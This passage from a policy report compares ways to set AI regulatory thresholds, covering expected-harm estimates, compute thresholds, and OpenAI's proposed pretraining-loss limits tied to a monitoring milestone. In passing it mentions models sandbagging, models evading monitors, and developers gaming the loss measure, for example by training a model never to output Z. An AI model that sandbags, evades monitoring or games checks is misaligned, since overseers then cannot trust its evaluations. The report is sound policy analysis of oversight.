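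The paper then adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It assigns a factor of one to public access through the developer's servers, less than one to restricted access, and possibly more than one to open weights. Open weights may get a higher factor because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. If the factors were 0.2 for restricted access and 3 for open weights, the model in the example would add $50 million under restricted access and $750 million with its weights published. Only the open release would exceed a common threshold of $500 million.

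The expected harm from an attack depends heavily on its chance of success. If an attack needs ten steps in a row and each works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 11% of the time. At 90% per step, it works about 35% of the time. An error of ten percentage points in the estimate for each step can therefore change the expected harm about threefold.

The paper considers a threshold of this kind workable for cyberattacks, but its success rates, attack volumes and release factors are illustrative guesses. Even the best-supported input, the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, is very uncertain. The paper uses an estimate of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. For biology, the paper concludes that there is too little evidence to support any number.

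A regulator can't avoid the problem of weak evidence by choosing a fixed threshold. It still has to decide how cautious the threshold should be, and in biology it would have to make up the number. A fixed threshold also applies the same caution to developers with excellent evidence and developers with almost none.

For AI that speeds up AI research, the paper proposes a threshold based on the rate of progress. Officials would measure past progress, fit a trend and check whether a new model breaks it. This would suit the policies of all three companies and stay useful longer than a fixed score. But if officials updated the trend every year, a year of very fast progress would make another equally fast year look normal.

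### How compute thresholds age

A compute threshold stays the same while developers learn to get more out of each operation. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> in a year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Lowering a threshold tenfold would make up for only about 15 months of progress.

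*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gave the clearest evidence that this has already happened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a reader pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". The discussion began with a bigger worry, that some plans for international agreements rely on monitoring every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If such training needs less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough.

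The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training FLOPs misses some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

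A lower threshold will cover more companies. David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned that a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs could burden smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts that threshold at about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models. This may be true of the largest models, but Kaplan's disclosure implies that many frontier models are within a factor of ten of the threshold.

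A legislature could plan for the threshold becoming outdated, for instance by having it fall by a set percentage every year unless officials stop it. The right percentage is hard to choose, because many new training methods help large runs much more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. If the threshold fell as fast as efficiency improves at the frontier, it could soon cover small developers whose efficiency had improved much less.

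### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Compute is an input to training, but on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on a result of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

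Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers take text that the model hasn't seen and check what probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39. At 50% its loss would be 0.69, and at 100% it would be zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.69 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

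Unlike the capability tests discussed earlier, loss doesn't depend on how well testers write prompts or how many attempts they allow, because they only have to run the model over a fixed text. It also doesn't go out of date the way a benchmark does when it becomes too easy.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured 13 models on text from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. The acceleration may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the researcher Toby Ord raised this possibility and that OpenAI acknowledged that it had little text to measure with, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains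 the acceleration.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces Pachocki's central paragraph. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He also expects current ways of auditing a model's behavior to work less well. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating such models and attacking their safety cases by the time anyone uses the models.

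He then proposes that developers commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. After the first milestone, developers could set a second limit and a second milestone.

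A fixed threshold with an evidence-based release would set the limit at one number, so a developer with excellent safety evidence would reach it at the same point as a careless one. Evidence would matter only for lifting the limit, and a monitoring tool that met nine-tenths of the milestone would leave it in place. Under a reducible margin, each partial result gives the developer a little more freedom.

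It is unclear whose evidence would count. Pachocki writes of "our ability" to monitor AI, which suggests that the whole field would move on together. In Kaplan's summary, each company waits until its own ability reaches the milestone. If the field moved together, each company would be tempted to let others pay for the monitoring research. Letting companies move separately would give them a strong incentive to do that research, because the one with the best monitoring would get ahead, but the less careful companies would then press for an easier milestone.

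Developers would also have to agree on the milestone well before anyone reached the limit, because there would be little time to negotiate afterward. At the recent pace, loss would fall through the whole window from 0.70 to 0.68 in about seven weeks, compared with 11 months at the earlier pace.

### Why critics don't want to rely on loss

Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

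Mowshowitz notes that in OpenAI's own data, loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except in the larger GPT-4.5. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

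Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a company trains an excellent model that never outputs the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and no limit would ever apply. Auditors would notice that trick, but they would find subtler ones harder to tell from ordinary design choices. They could read the training code and data, or briefly train the model further to recover whatever the company had hidden, much as testers can fine-tune a model that might be sandbagging.

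Comparing losses across companies is a smaller problem. Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104, but one splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses are 0.80 and 0.58. Evaluators could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment was easy. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could assemble a shared set of test text without much trouble.

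The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks a model practices on, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track models' overall capability after training, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Those measures cover more of the danger, but unlike loss, they depend on how well testers can elicit a model's abilities, which is uncertain.

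Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim's post, objected to the release condition, arguing that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a milestone that required such evidence could keep the limit in place for years, and companies under commercial pressure would probably settle for a weaker one.

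This objection is persuasive against any promise that the evidence will show it is safe to continue, but a milestone can be more modest. Officials could require a monitor to catch a stated share of misbehavior in blind tests, including cases that arose naturally, and to keep catching it when a model knew about the monitor. Interpretability tools haven't met a standard like that either, but everyone could see whether one had. Once a tool met the standard, the limit would lift because monitoring had improved by a known amount, and the remaining danger would still need other safeguards.

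Stein-Perlman prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and move some of the compute to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. The cap is a fixed threshold that requires no model testing, but it requires the kind of internal figures that Anthropic declined to let METR check in November.

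One reason for capping research is that a limit on training leaves companies free to keep inventing better methods, which someone could steal or the companies could apply all at once when the limit lifted. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on loss would be good on balance if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because the extra time is useful unless faster progress later outweighs it. Davidmanheim's own, stricter view is that all training should stop until developers have agreed on rules.

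### What caution costs

A cautious default also has drawbacks, and the largest is probably the delay of useful models. Suppose a model would be worth $50 million a day to its users, and an attack that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, counting each death as $10 million. The regulator in the invented schedule assumed a risk of 25 in a million a year at the default margin. Removing that risk for a year would be worth $250 million. Safeguards that cost $50 million and removed most of it would be well worth buying, but a two-month delay would cost users $3 billion and would be worthwhile only if it prevented a risk of at least 300 in a million.

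These numbers are invented, and someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would put in a much larger loss. The calculation also leaves out the benefits lost to safeguards, such as when a filter refuses to answer legitimate biology questions. Still, the numbers suggest that a regulator should usually apply a default margin through safeguards and restricted access, and delay only models with a much higher assumed risk.

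A default that applied to everyone would hurt small developers most, because a $10 million test costs a start-up as much as it costs Anthropic. Sacks made a similar complaint in October about a draft federal bill that he attributed to Anthropic. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed entry threshold addresses part of this complaint, since companies below it would be exempt. The threshold could also depend on a company's revenue or on how capable its model is compared with models already on the market. Shared trials funded by fees on larger companies would help the start-ups above the threshold.

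Competition from abroad is harder to deal with. Even if a margin covers every company that sells in the regulator's market, domestic developers could lose sales elsewhere, and the rule doesn't stop a foreign developer from building a dangerous model. These are stronger objections to rules that halt training than to rules that require companies to filter dangerous answers and restrict access, because a company can follow the second kind while continuing its research and keeping most of its customers.

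A cautious default may in practice amount to a ban on open-weight models, because evidence about filters or account checks does little to justify a smaller margin when people can run their own copies. In July 2026, the US government was considering limits on open-weight models, partly in response to Chinese ones. Techdirt reported that Nvidia organized an open letter against such limits, which OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic did not sign. Mike Masnick argued in the article's headline that Anthropic opposed banning open-weight models but wanted to ban "everything that makes them good".

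Open weights let researchers inspect a model and let small companies adapt it cheaply, so withholding them would be a real loss. But the risks of releasing them are also harder to reverse, which is a good reason for a larger margin. A developer could offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights once months of use and attempted attacks had produced better evidence. If equally capable open models were already available, the delay would do less harm, and publishing the weights would usually add little danger.

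### Choosing by hazard, tests and staff

The better rule depends on how bad the harm could be, how well tests measure it and how many competent reviewers the regulator has.

| Situation | Rule that fits best | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm, good tests | Fixed capability threshold with a required test | Routine cyberattacks on a standard simulated network |
| Grave harm, mediocre tests, strong regulator | Default margin that evidence can reduce | Help for novices with biological weapons |
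| Grave harm, mediocre tests, weak regulator | Strict fixed threshold with few exceptions | The same danger, in a country with ten reviewers |
| Grave harm, no convincing test | Fixed limit with an evidence-based release | Models that may evade monitoring |
| Little sign of danger, small developer | Exemption below an entry threshold | A start-up's translation model |

A fixed threshold can be the better rule when the officials who review evidence are overworked. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous. A fixed threshold misses two of them, while careful review misses only one and burdens fewer safe models. If officials approve some applications without reading them, however, they miss every dangerous model among those. Once they do this with more than one application in nine, they miss more dangerous models than the fixed threshold does.

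A regulator can combine the two rules. The simplest way is to use a compute threshold to decide which developers have obligations, then apply a default margin to those above it. The EU's 10<sup>25</sup> presumption could serve as the threshold. Officials would have to lower it from time to time, but they wouldn't have to rely on it to measure danger.

Another hybrid sets two fixed thresholds for each test, a lower one for quick testing and a higher one for thorough testing. If a score of 50 triggers extra safeguards after a full test by outside experts, a score of 30 could trigger them after a quick test by the developer. This is a reducible margin with a single step. It leaves little to bargain over, and a company that scores 40 on the quick test has a reason to pay for the full one. A regulator with a small staff could start with this rule and add steps as it hired more reviewers.
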